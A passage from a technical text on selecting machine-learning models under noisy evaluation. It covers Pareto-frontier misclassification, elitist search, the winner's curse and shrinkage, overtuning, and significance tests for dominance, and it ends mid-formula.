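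*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026), which looks for the frontier among language models compared head-to-head, builds this asymmetry into its measure of difficulty. The margin by which one model dominates another is its smallest advantage on any objective. The difficulty of ruling out a dominated model depends on the largest margin by which any rival dominates it, because one clear dominator is enough. Confirming that a model belongs on the frontier requires separating it from every rival, so the closest rival determines the difficulty.

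### Keeping a dominated model and losing a good one

In the opening section's example, noise kept a dominated model on the frontier and removed a good one. Hunter, Applegate and colleagues (2019), in *An Introduction to Multiobjective Simulation Optimization*, call these errors misclassification by inclusion and misclassification by exclusion. Lee, Chew and colleagues (2010), in *Finding the non-dominated Pareto set for multi-objective simulation models*, had already defined a probability for each. Even so, many search methods ignore these errors and often take the frontier directly from the observed averages, as *Bi-objective Ranking and Selection Using Stochastic Kriging* (2022) points out.

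One bad score can cause both errors, as B's unlucky error rate did in that example.

The probability of a false inclusion is hard to calculate because the dominated model must appear undominated by every model on the true frontier, and all of those comparisons share its measured score. With two objectives, Feldman and Hunter avoid this difficulty by treating the frontier as known and placing an imaginary model at each of its inner corners. Each imaginary model combines the worse value on each objective from two neighbouring frontier models. They add one more at each end, with no limit on one of the objectives. A dominated model appears on the frontier exactly when it measures better than at least one of these imaginary models on both objectives.

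In the four-model table from the opening section, models B and D form a corner at 6% error and 40 cents. Model C costs 25 cents, so it gets onto the frontier whenever its measured error is below 6%. Its expected error is 7%, but on 500 items its measured error will be below 6% about 19% of the time.

Deleting a good model is harder to correct than keeping a dominated one. If a dominated model stays on the frontier, another round of measurements can still reveal the mistake, though this takes extra runs and someone may deploy the model before then. A deleted model gets no further measurements, so the developer won't find out that it was good. When measurements are few, it therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence for deleting a model than for keeping it, and to save the scores and configurations of deleted models so that some can be tested again.

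Feldman and Hunter show, however, that when dominated candidates greatly outnumber the good ones, the best allocation of measurements guards only against false inclusion. Candidates on the frontier have so many competitors that they receive most of the measurements, so one is unlikely to falsely exclude another. But every candidate also keeps receiving a share of the budget, so no exclusion is final. A developer who measures each model once and deletes the apparent losers has neither the extra measurements on the frontier nor a way to reverse a false exclusion.

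### Search algorithms that keep their elite

Many tuning tools search with an evolutionary algorithm, which creates new candidates by altering and combining the best ones found so far. Most such algorithms for several objectives are elitist, meaning they carry the best candidates from each round into the next. NSGA-II, one of the most widely used, puts parents and offspring in one pool, sorts them by dominance and discards the worse half. Elitism guarantees that the search never loses its best candidate when evaluations are noise-free, but when they are noisy, the algorithm may instead keep a candidate with a lucky score.

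With the same noise as before, about one candidate in 220 will measure at least 1.5 points better than its expected score on both objectives. A search over a few hundred configurations will probably contain one. If the algorithm stores that score and never measures the candidate again, a challenger that truly dominates it by 1 point on both objectives will appear to do so only about 10% of the time, and will appear to be dominated by it 48% of the time. If the algorithm took new measurements of both candidates, these figures would be 58% and 6%. The lucky candidate also produces offspring for as long as it survives. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* warns that such candidates may stay on the frontier permanently.

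Shir, Roslund and colleagues (2011), in *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms*, tested how often an elitist algorithm should re-measure its stored candidates. They ran it 30 times without re-measuring them, 30 times re-measuring them every generation and 30 times re-measuring them every tenth generation. The noise disturbed the candidates' settings rather than their scores. Without re-measurement, the reported frontier looked close to the true one, but when the team recalculated the scores without noise, the candidates were bunched in a few places along the frontier. A few leading candidates had taken over the population, because near-copies of them with lucky scores could appear to cover the rest of the frontier.

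Re-evaluating in every generation gave the worst results of the three, and re-evaluating in every tenth gave the best. This matched earlier theory for a single objective, which also favoured occasional re-evaluation.

#### When re-evaluation does harm

Two mathematical analyses help explain why constant re-evaluation can do worse than none. *Runtime Analyses of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Noise* (Dinot, Doerr and colleagues, 2023) studies a simple algorithm whose candidates are strings of *n* bits. The two objectives are to maximize the number of ones and the number of zeros. Increasing one number decreases the other, so every string is on the frontier, and the algorithm has to find a string for each possible number of ones. The noise occasionally flips one bit before the count.

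When the algorithm measured each string once and stored the score, noise at a rate of order 1/*n* increased the running time by at most a constant factor. When it remeasured every string in each round, any noise rate well above log(*n*)/*n*² made the running time grow faster than any power of *n*. With stored scores, the algorithm removes a string only when a new one with the same score replaces it, so the set of stored scores never shrinks. With fresh scores, two old strings can appear to have equal scores, and the algorithm then deletes one of them.

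In the screening example, two models that truly trade off have a 36% chance of false dominance when measured once. If an algorithm replaces their scores with new ones in every round and deletes any model that appears dominated, it has a 90% chance of deleting one of them within five rounds. Averaging each new score with the old ones protects good models much better. Dinot and colleagues acknowledge that repeated sampling can make algorithms more robust to noise, but the version they analysed uses only the latest score.

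Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, found a similar result for one objective. Their algorithm keeps a single string, changes it at random, and accepts the new version if its measured score is at least as high. The score is the number of ones before the first zero. The algorithm tolerated noise in a constant fraction of measurements when it stored scores, but again only at rates of about log(*n*)/*n*² when it re-evaluated the string at every step. A stored score that is too high does little lasting harm in this problem, because the search soon finds a string whose true score is that high.

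This explanation holds only if the search's changes affect the score more than the noise does. That may be true early in a tuning run, when configurations differ widely, but it is much less likely near the end. The standard deviation between seeds in Verma's reinforcement-learning experiments was about 5 points, so a change worth 2 or 3 points would be smaller than the noise. Also, in the bit-string problem, some string's true score always matches the lucky score, but with normally distributed noise, a lucky score can be better than any configuration's expected score. Only another lucky measurement can then displace it.

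Stored scores can also make a search fail. Dinot and colleagues describe earlier work on an algorithm that looks for the shortest path through a network with random travel times. When the algorithm kept its best path without measuring it again, it could not solve some of these problems in a reasonable time. It solved many of them efficiently when it measured the best path again for each comparison with a new one.

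## Why the best measured models score worse when tested again

Suppose a developer trains twenty models whose true accuracy is exactly 80% and measures each one with noise of 1 percentage point. The best of the twenty scores will be about 81.9%. If the developer tests that model again on new items, it will score 80% on average. The developer picked the model for its high score, and the highest of twenty scores is usually one that noise has raised. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse.

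### The expected maximum of several noisy scores

For *K* models with equal true scores μ and independent, normally distributed noise, the highest measured score falls below a given value only if all *K* scores do. The probability of that is Φ(z)^K, where *z* is the distance between that value and μ in standard deviations. Differentiating gives the density of the highest score, and its mean is

κ_K = ∫ z · K · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

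where φ is the density of a standard normal variable. The best measured score is therefore μ + κ_K·σ on average.

| Number of models (*K*) | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ_K | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 3.04 |

The bias is proportional to the noise but grows slowly with the number of models. Going from 20 models to 500 raises it by about 60%.

Here σ includes only evaluation noise if the developer ships the trained weights, but it also includes training noise if the developer trains a new model with the same recipe.

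Testing all the models on the same items reduces the bias, because an easy set of items raises every score and favours no model. If the noise in any two scores has a correlation of ρ, the bias is κ_K·σ·√(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

The curse also occurs when the models' true scores differ. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner's measured score is at least as high as that of the truly best model, and its true score is no higher. The winner's score therefore overstates its true value by at least as much as the best model's score does. The best model's error averages zero because which model is truly best doesn't depend on the measurements. The winner's average overstatement therefore can't be negative, and it is positive whenever noise could make the wrong model win.

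Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. They simulated three options with equal gaps between their true values, but an error in the simulation made the curse look too small. The corrected figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overstatement of the winner | Chance of picking the best option |
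|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85σ | 33% |
| 1σ | 0.54σ | 73% |
| 2σ | 0.21σ | 92% |
| 3σ | 0.07σ | 98% |

For a gap of 1σ, the original paper had put the overstatement at only 0.22σ.

### Correcting the winner's score

A developer can correct for the curse by estimating how much of the spread between scores is noise. Suppose the candidates' true scores follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation σ_μ, and the noise is independent of them. The measured scores then have a variance of σ_μ² + σ², and their covariance with the true scores is σ_μ². For normally distributed quantities, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance:

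expected true score = m + b · (measured score − m), with b = σ_μ² / (σ_μ² + σ²)

This correction is called shrinkage because it moves every score toward the average. If noise accounts for half of the variance, *b* is 0.5, and a model that measured 3 points above the average is probably only 1.5 points above it.

The expected size of the curse also depends on *b*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies systems that repeatedly keep the best of several changes, gives the winner's overstatement as (1 − b)·σ_x·κ_K, where σ_x is the standard deviation of the measured scores. Suppose the twenty models' true accuracies average 80%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same as the noise. The best measured score will then average 82.6%, but that model's true accuracy will average 81.3%, so half of its measured lead over the average is real.

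A developer can estimate *b* by taking the variance of the measured scores and subtracting σ², which comes from repeat runs. If nothing is left, the scores provide no evidence that the models differ.

The shrinkage formula does not contain *K*, the number of candidates. The winner tends to measure further above the average among 500 candidates than among 20, so shrinking that gap by the same fraction removes more points. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proves that shrinkage needs no separate correction for selection if the assumed distribution of true scores is right.

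Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged when every score is equally noisy, but it can change which configuration is chosen when the noise differs. Suppose *m* is 80% and σ_μ is 2 points. One configuration measures 83.0% with noise of 1 point, and another measures 83.5% with noise of 2 points. Their corrected scores are 82.4% and 81.75%, so the first is the better choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that choosing by corrected scores gives, on average, a true score at least as high as choosing by measured ones.

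Both proofs assume that the developer knows the distribution of true scores. A few failed training runs can break the assumption that this distribution is normal. If 18 of 20 configurations score around 80% and two collapse to 40%, the large spread pushes *b* close to 1 and the correction almost disappears. The developer should set such failures aside before estimating *b*. The developer can also correct too much. In simulations of randomized experiments, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found the largest bias when the options were nearly tied. When one option was clearly ahead, its uncorrected score was often the more accurate estimate, because the corrections added more error than they removed.

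### A frontier made up of winners

Every model on an observed frontier got there partly because of its measured scores, so the curse affects the whole frontier. In the earlier example of ten configurations with identical expected scores on two objectives, an average of about 2.9 are on the observed frontier. Their measured scores are on average 0.67σ better than their expected scores on each objective. However, the model with the best measured score on the first objective is on the frontier whatever its second score, so its second score is unbiased, while its first is on average 1.54σ too good.

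If one objective is known exactly, the bias in the other increases along the frontier. Suppose ten models have the same true error rate but different costs. The cheapest is always on the frontier, whatever its measured error rate, so that measurement is unbiased. The most expensive is on the frontier only if its measured error rate is the lowest of the ten, in which case it is 1.54σ too low on average. More expensive models on the frontier therefore seem more accurate to the developer, even though the cheapest is just as accurate.

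In *Dual-stage optimizer for systematic overestimation adjustment applied to multi-objective genetic algorithms*, Cattelani and Fortino (2023) found a similar pattern in medical data. They searched for sets of genes that identify the subtype of a cancer, aiming for high accuracy and few genes. Accuracy was overestimated more for the larger sets on the frontier than for the smaller ones. Selection may not be the only reason, because larger gene sets also give a model more ways to overfit.

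A developer can shrink the scores on each objective separately. If all the models' scores on each objective are equally noisy, shrinkage keeps the models in the same order, so the same models stay on the frontier. The hypervolume is then more realistic, but shrinkage doesn't reduce false dominance.

### A biased estimate or a wrong choice

In the opening example, the winner's score was almost two points too high, but the choice did no harm because all twenty models were equally good. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) also distinguishes the curse, which is an over-optimistic estimate, from a bad decision.

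Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested this with 36,000 trained models, using eight architectures on each of five image and language tasks. In each of 30 repeats per architecture, they drew 30 random hyperparameter settings, then picked the best model by validation score and the best by test score. Picking by test score inflated the reported accuracy on every task, but the inflation was often small compared with other sources of noise, and both methods often picked the same model. Tuning all the architectures on the test set hardly changed their ranking.

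Each architecture had the same number of attempts in this experiment, which probably helped preserve the ranking. The formula for κ_K would give an architecture with 500 attempts a boost of 3.04σ, compared with 2.04σ for one with 30. Fregonara and colleagues warn that it is unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data.

*Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) also found little harm from repeated selection. In searches of up to 200 evaluations, validation and test results improved together, with only a small gap between them.

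#### How often tuning makes the choice worse

Selection does harm when a configuration with a lucky validation score replaces a better one. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) calls this overtuning. During a search, the incumbent is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Overtuning is the incumbent's true error minus the lowest true error of any incumbent up to that point. It is zero if the search never replaced an incumbent with a worse one.

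They distinguish overtuning from meta-overfitting, which is the gap between the incumbent's validation error and its true error. In one of their examples, a second configuration lowers the validation error from 30% to 20% and the true error from 40% to 35%. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 15, but there is no overtuning because the search chose the configuration with the lower true error.

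To compare overtuning across tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide it by the largest improvement in true error that any incumbent achieved over the first configuration. A value of 0.1 means that the search lost a tenth of that improvement, and a value of 1 means that it lost all of it. Above 1, which they call severe, the final choice is worse than the first configuration tried.

In seven published collections of tuning runs, about 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, 70% had a ratio below 0.1, and about 10% showed severe overtuning. The true error was estimated on separate test data.

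These shares exclude the roughly 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because dividing by such a small gain is unstable. In some of the excluded runs, all configurations performed about the same, so overtuning could do little harm. Others may have been among the worst cases, because a run in which every later incumbent was worse than the first also shows no improvement. The share of all runs with severe overtuning could therefore be lower or higher than 10%.

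Overtuning also varied widely between collections. The neural networks that Klein and Hutter trained showed almost none. In two other collections, more than half of the runs showed some overtuning, and more than 15% showed severe overtuning.

#### Data, resampling and search method

Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) produced one of those two collections for *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, varying the conditions systematically. Schneider and colleagues used 14,400 runs from this collection, each a random search over 500 configurations, to estimate the effect of each condition while holding the others fixed.

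| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Size of overtuning when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 data points instead of 500 | −47% | −34% |
| 5-fold cross-validation instead of one holdout split | −25% | −27% |
| 5-fold cross-validation repeated five times | −38% | −39% |

More data and repeated cross-validation both reduce the noise in each score (the σ in the winner's curse). They also helped the searches find configurations with lower true error. However, repeated cross-validation trains 25 models per configuration instead of the one needed for a holdout split.

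Trying more configurations increased the risk of overtuning, though the effect levelled off later in the search. That is not a reason to tune less. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, a search tries ten configurations and selects one with an error of 22%, passing over one with 20%. A developer who tries only one configuration cannot overtune, but ends up with an error of 35%.

Bayesian optimization had a mixed effect on overtuning. It uses a surrogate model, fitted to the runs so far, to decide what to try next. Compared with random search, two such methods, HEBO and SMAC3, raised the odds of any overtuning by 9% and 21% respectively, but reduced its size by about a quarter. HEBO also found configurations with slightly better true performance than random search did, while SMAC3's were about as good. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the surrogate may smooth over some of the noise.

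### Six finalists on fresh seeds

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) shows how much the best scores in a search can change on new seeds. Metoyer looked for extra rewards, such as one for picking up an object, that would help a reinforcement-learning agent learn two grid-world tasks. One search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a normal distribution and gradually moves it toward the best ones. The other drew candidates at random. Each search tried 120 candidates with three seeds per task, and Metoyer then trained agents with the top three from each search on ten fresh seeds per task. The score is the agent's average success rate over training.

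| Finalist | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, first | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES, second | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES, third | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search, first | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search, second | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search, third | 0.510 | 0.619 |

When retested, all three CMA-ES finalists scored worse and all three random-search finalists scored better, which reversed the order of the two groups. The winner's curse can explain the CMA-ES declines. It is strongest when candidates have nearly equal true scores, and many CMA-ES candidates may have had such scores because the method concentrates on similar candidates as it proceeds.

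But the curse cannot explain why the other three scores rose. The two groups of finalists were retested on different seeds, and Metoyer's competing explanation is that the random-search group may have got easier ones. Differences between the processors that ran the training added further noise. Metoyer tested neither explanation.

Metoyer later trained agents with the best retested candidate from each search on another 20 seeds per task, using the same seeds for both candidates. Averaged over the two tasks, the CMA-ES candidate scored 0.593, almost exactly its retest score of 0.596. The random-search candidate scored 0.581, below both its retest score of 0.632 and its search score of 0.610. So the CMA-ES candidate's search score seems to have been too high, while the random-search candidate's rise in the retest looks like luck. That retest score was also the best of three, so it was subject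 to a small winner's curse.

### How well the remedies work

#### Reshuffled data splits

Developers usually score every configuration on the same training-validation split. Nagler and colleagues tested reshuffling, which draws a new random split for each configuration. If a single holdout split uses a fraction α of the data for validation, reshuffling leaves the amount of noise in each score unchanged but multiplies the covariance between the noise in two scores by α. Using 20% of the data for validation therefore cuts the covariance by 80%. Reshuffling has almost no effect on cross-validation, because cross-validation uses every data point for validation exactly once however it divides the data.

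Reshuffling the validation split for each configuration reduces the noise that configurations share, which increases the winner's curse and makes the best score less trustworthy. It can still lead to a better choice of configuration. An unlucky set of validation items in a fixed split can make a whole group of similar, good configurations look bad at once. If each configuration gets a new split, at least one of that group will probably get a fair or lucky score.

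Reshuffling the split hurts when the shared noise moves all the scores up or down together, because a fixed split then preserves their order. In simulations, reshuffling helped when many configurations were nearly as good as the best and their noise was only weakly correlated. It hurt when the noise was strongly correlated, and a weaker correlation was enough to make it hurt when the best configuration was far better than its neighbours.

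In tuning experiments on real data, reshuffled holdout often performed as well as 5-fold cross-validation with much less computation. When Schneider and colleagues reanalysed these data, they found that reshuffling made overtuning slightly more common overall, but clearly helped when models were tuned on a single holdout split scored by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In that setting, reshuffling reduced the odds of overtuning by 23% and brought the chosen configuration's true score 0.006 closer to the best one available. It also widened the gap between validation and test scores by 0.055, which made the validation score a worse estimate of the model's performance.

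#### Selection by predicted mean

A developer can also choose the configuration that a surrogate model predicts will score best, instead of the one with the best measured score. The surrogate bases each prediction partly on the scores of similar configurations, so a single lucky run has less influence. This works like shrinkage, but it pulls each score toward those of similar configurations instead of toward the overall average.

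The main evidence for selecting by predicted mean is a 2018 study by Lévesque. According to Schneider and colleagues, the study tuned one type of classifier on 118 datasets and found that selecting this way could improve results beyond what reshuffling achieved. The reanalysis could not test this because the Bayesian optimization runs in the data from Nagler and colleagues did not select by predicted mean.

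The winner's curse also arises when a developer chooses a configuration by its predicted score, especially if the surrogate has the wrong shape. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model is very accurate on average over past data but predicts the best outcome at the end of its range, where the true outcome is zero. Splitting the data into separate samples does not prevent this error, so the developer still has to train the chosen configuration and measure it.

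#### A separate selection set

If a developer picks the winner on one set of data and scores it on an independent second set, the winner's curse does not bias the second score. *Valuing Winners* found in simulations that splitting the sample this way brought the bias close to zero. But splitting leaves less data for each step, so both the choice and the final estimate are noisier.

If a developer uses the second set to choose among several finalists instead of only to score one winner, the second scores also go through selection, as they did in Metoyer's retest. An unbiased estimate then requires a third measurement. In Lévesque's experiments, holding out a separate selection set made the chosen models worse because it left less data for tuning. A developer with little data may therefore do better to choose by cross-validation and keep any separate data for a final test.

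#### DOSA-MO

The remedies so far were designed for a single objective. Cattelani and Fortino developed DOSA-MO, which estimates how much a search overstates the models on a frontier and uses the estimate during a second search. It works in three steps:

1. DOSA-MO divides the training data into parts and runs a multi-objective search several times, leaving out a different part each time. It then scores each resulting frontier on the part left out. The difference between a model's score in the search and its score on the left-out data is its overestimation.
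2. For each objective, it trains a regression model to predict the overestimation from the model's original score, the standard deviation of that score and the number of genes used. Models count for more in this training if a small change in their score would have a large effect on the hypervolume.
3. It runs a new search on all the training data and subtracts the predicted overestimation from every score. The corrections can therefore affect which models survive.

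Cattelani and Fortino tested it on kidney and breast cancer data in eight setups, one pair of which used patients from a separate Swedish study as test data. They compared five regression methods with an uncorrected search. Their more detailed measure of estimation error, Pareto delta, is

P_Δ = (1/m) Σⱼ Σᵢ |xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ| · ∂H/∂xᵢⱼ

where xᵢⱼ is the expected score of model *i* on objective *j*, x′ᵢⱼ is its score on new data, *m* is the number of objectives and *H* is the hypervolume of the expected scores. Errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out in this measure, as they can when one only compares the expected and actual hypervolumes.

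The two methods that use decision trees gave the best estimates, with a lower Pareto delta than the uncorrected search in every setup, but they did not significantly improve the gene sets. Two other methods did better on cross hypervolume, which measures how well the whole frontier performs on new data. One was support vector regression, which fits a smooth curve, and the other subtracted the weighted median overestimation from every score. Each beat the uncorrected search in seven of the eight setups.

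The median's success is puzzling because subtracting the same number from every model's accuracy can't change which models dominate which. Cattelani and Fortino note that a constant correction is not enough to improve selection. Cross hypervolume depends partly on the expected scores, so both better estimates and better gene sets may have raised it. Random differences between searches may also have contributed. The evidence that DOSA-MO corrects overestimation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it finds better models.

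The method took about twice as long as an uncorrected search, even with smaller searches in the first step. Its predictions may also be less accurate during the new search, because the regression models are trained on the frontiers of uncorrected searches and their corrections lead the new search to different models. Cattelani and Fortino call this a "moving target" problem.

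## Testing whether one model really dominates another

A developer who deletes every model that appears dominated will lose some good ones. Significance tests can limit how often this happens. To test whether A dominates B, the developer tests each objective separately and concludes that it does only if A passes on all of them. The right test for an objective depends on which parts of the experiment the developer repeated.

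### Choosing a test for each objective

The developer should score both models on the same items, so that the difficulty of the items largely cancels out. If each answer is either right or wrong, the developer can use McNemar's test, which counts only the items that exactly one model got wrong. If the models were equally accurate, each would get about half of these items wrong.

Suppose A and B screen the same 500 healthy and 500 sick patients:

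| Patients | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Both wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (false positives) | 10 | 25 | 15 | 0.008 |
| Sick (false negatives) | 10 | 18 | 20 | 0.09 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this favourable to A if the two models were equally good. It is one-sided because the claim is that A is better. If the developer had tested the models on separate groups of healthy patients and still got error rates of 5% and 8%, the p-value would have been 0.027 instead of 0.008. For graded scores, the equivalent is a paired t-test, which divides the average difference per item by its standard error.

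These tests apply only to the two trained models. Dietterich recommended McNemar's test in 1998 for algorithms that can be run only once, but warned that it does not measure how much the results would vary with retraining. To compare training recipes, the developer has to treat each training run as one observation.

If the two recipes used unrelated seeds, Welch's test is a good default. It divides the difference between the average scores by √(s²_A/n_A + s²_B/n_B), where s² is the variance between a recipe's runs and n is the number of runs. Unlike the standard t-test, it does not assume that both recipes are equally noisy. That assumption matters most when the noisier recipe has fewer runs, as a new recipe might. Suppose A has an average error of 5% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and B has an average error of 6% over three runs, with a standard deviation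 of 1.5 points. The standard t-test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.04, but Welch's test gives about 0.18.

If both recipes were trained and tested on the same series of data splits, the developer can pair the runs by split. But the splits usually share training data, so an ordinary paired test understates the uncertainty, much as the usual error bars in cross-validation do.

Some measures, such as the ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served groups, have no simple formula for the standard error. For these, the developer can use the bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from the existing data and recalculates the difference each time. The developer resamples items when comparing trained models but has to resample whole runs when comparing recipes, because resampling items can make a difference between seeds look like a real gain, as it did for Hoque and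 Hossain.

### Why every objective has to pass

In the screening example, A scored better than B on both objectives, but the p-value for its advantage on false negatives is 0.09. The p-value for the claim that A dominates B is the largest of the p-values for the separate objectives, so the developer cannot make that claim at the 5% level.

Testing whether A is better than B on both objectives doesn't require a stricter threshold for each test, because A must pass both. A stricter threshold is usually needed when passing any one test is enough to support the claim, since each test is then another chance for a false positive. If A is not truly better on both objectives, it is no better on at least one, and it passes that test at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the other test as well cannot raise the risk. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. If the noise is independent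 between objectives, the risk comes close to 5% only when A is far better on one objective and equal on the other, and it is 0.25% when A and B are equal on both.

#### Margins for "at least as good"

Requiring A to be better on every objective is stricter than the definition of dominance, which allows ties. But no finite amount of data can show that two noisy scores have exactly the same expected value. The developer can instead use a non-inferiority test, which involves choosing a margin, the largest shortfall that would not matter in practice, and testing whether any shortfall in A's expected score is smaller than that.

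In the example, A's measured false-negative rate is 1.6 points lower than B's, with a standard error of 1.06 points. The lower end of the one-sided 95% interval is 1.6 − 1.645 × 1.06, or about −0.14. A could be slightly worse than B, but probably by no more than 0.14 points, so it passes a test that allows it to be up to half a point worse. That margin allows up to one more missed case for every 200 sick patients, and whether this is acceptable is a medical question. The developer should choose the margin before seeing the scores, because almost any model passes if the margin is wide enough.

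A also has to be strictly better on at least one objective. Passing a single test is enough here, so this part does need a correction for multiple tests. With two independent tests at 5%, the chance of a false pass is almost 10%. The developer can either name the objective in advance or test each one at 2.5%. A's p-value on the false-positive objective is 0.008, which passes either way.

An objective that is known exactly needs no test. If A is cheaper than B, it is already strictly better on one objective, so it only has to pass the non-inferiority test on error rate to show dominance.

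#### Power on several objectives

Requiring every test to pass makes true dominance harder to detect. If each of two independent tests has 80% power, both will pass 64% of the time. With four objectives, this falls to 41%. Positively correlated noise raises these figures. For two objectives, the chance that both tests pass is between 60% and 80% whatever the correlation.

To have an 80% chance of passing both independent tests, a developer needs about 89% power on each, since 0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8. With one-sided tests, the earlier seed-count formula gives about 36% more runs than testing a single objective at 80% power. The objective with the smallest gap relative to its noise determines how many runs are needed.

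### Testing many pairs

The 5% limit applies to one claim about one pair. Suppose 20 models have different costs, and each has a very slightly lower true error rate than the next cheaper one, so none dominates another. If the developer tests whether the cheaper model in each of the 190 pairs also has a lower error rate, about nine or ten tests will pass by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/190, or 0.00026. This keeps the chance of making any false claim at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and detects at least as many true differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/190, the next with 0.05/189, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Neither method requires independent tests, which matters because many of the comparisons share a model.

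With a threshold of 0.00026, keeping 80% power on one objective takes about three times as many runs as a single test at 5%. The developer can reduce this number by testing fewer pairs. One dominating model is enough to show that a model is dominated, so the developer can use the existing scores to pick the most likely dominating model for each model, then test only those pairs on new measurements. This requires at most 19 tests and about twice as many runs as a single test at 5%. If the developer picks and tests the pairs on the same scores, the correction still has to cover all 190 pairs.

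The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false claims among all claims made. It may therefore suit a developer who will measure the apparent losers again before deleting them. Its usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in certain ways. Dominance tests can violate this requirement, because an unlucky score for B makes B look worse than A and less likely to look better than C.

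A claim that B belongs on the frontier requires the opposite corrections. For each rival, B has to be better on at least one objective. B must pass the test against every rival, so the developer doesn't need to correct for the number of rivals. But a win on any one objective is enough to pass each test, so the developer has to correct for the number of objectives.

### No significant difference is not equality

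A test may miss a real difference because there are too few runs. Suppose the noise is 1 point and each recipe has three runs. A one-sided test at the 5% level then misses a true difference of 1 point about two thirds of the time, even when the developer knows the noise level exactly.

To show that two recipes are practically equal, the developer has to show that they differ by less than some margin m. The test is whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference fits between −m and +m. If the noise and the margin are both 1 point and the recipes are truly equal, the developer needs about 18 runs of each for an 80% chance of passing. With fewer runs, the result is often "undecided".

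Some dominance rules ignore this distinction. In *A Non-Parametric Statistical Dominance Operator for Noisy Multiobjective Optimization*, Phan and Suzuki compare two candidates' repeated scores with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one candidate's ranks are significantly better. Under their rule, candidate A dominates B if A is significantly better on at least one objective and B is not significantly better on any.

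The second condition treats a lack of evidence as a tie. Suppose A is far better on false positives but truly 1 point worse on false negatives, with five measurements of each model and noise of 1 point. An ordinary test at the 5% level would miss B's advantage 53% of the time, and the rule would then wrongly declare B dominated. If A had to test significantly better on both error types, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time.

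Raising the confidence level makes the problem worse, because B's real advantage is then more likely to go unnoticed. Phan and Suzuki used a level of only 55%, at which a difference counts as significant even if chance alone would produce it 45% of the time. This keeps their rule close to a plain comparison of ranks, which may be useful inside a search but does not support a final claim of dominance.

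In their experiments, the rule helped NSGA-II find better candidates, mainly when the noise had extreme outliers. They measured each candidate 20 times and reported the hypervolume as a share of the true frontier's. On one problem with many outliers, NSGA-II reached 0.92 with their rule and 0.70 when it compared averages. Comparing medians worked just as well as the rule there. With normal noise, the rule and averaging performed similarly on most problems.

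The rule also isn't transitive. A can dominate B and B can dominate C without A dominating C, and with enough noise C may even dominate A. Phan and Suzuki treat every candidate in such a loop as undominated.

### The probability of dominance

Instead of a yes-or-no test, a developer can estimate the probability that A dominates B. Teich (2001), in *Pareto-Front Exploration with Uncertain Objectives*, developed this idea for scores known only to lie within intervals. The formula by Hughes mentioned earlier covers normally distributed noise. For an objective to be minimized, the probability that A has the better expected score is

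P = Φ((ȳ_B − ȳ_A) / √(σ²_A/n_A + σ²_B/n_B))

where ȳ is a model's average measured score, σ its noise and n its number of measurements. If the noise is independent across objectives, multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of dominance.

Suppose A measures 1 point better than B on both objectives, with noise of 1 point and four measurements of each model. The probability that A is truly better is 92% on each objective and 85% on both. This result would not pass a significance test for dominance, because each p-value is 0.08. Under this formula, the probability for one objective is 1 minus the one-sided p-value.

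The two approaches diverge as objectives are added. If each of eight objectives had a p-value of 0.05, the model would just pass the intersection-union test, but the product of the eight probabilities would give only a 66% chance of dominance. The test limits how often the developer makes a false claim, while the product estimates how likely this particular claim is to be true.

That estimate assumes that every possible gap between the models was equally plausible before any measurement. It is therefore too confident when the candidates' true scores are close together, and it is also affected by the winner's curse. Shrinking the averages helps, and if noise accounts for half of their variance, it lowers the 85% in this example to 71%.

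#### Estimating the noise

The formula also needs a good estimate of the noise. Fieldsend and Everson simulated ten measurements each of two candidates, one of which was truly better by 0.1 on both objectives. The formula gave a 63% probability that the better candidate dominated the other when it used the true noise levels, but 56% when it used noise estimated from the measurements.

To improve the estimate, they pool the noise across candidates as a search proceeds. They describe what is known about the variance with two numbers, a and b. After measuring a new candidate n times, with a sample variance of S², they update them to

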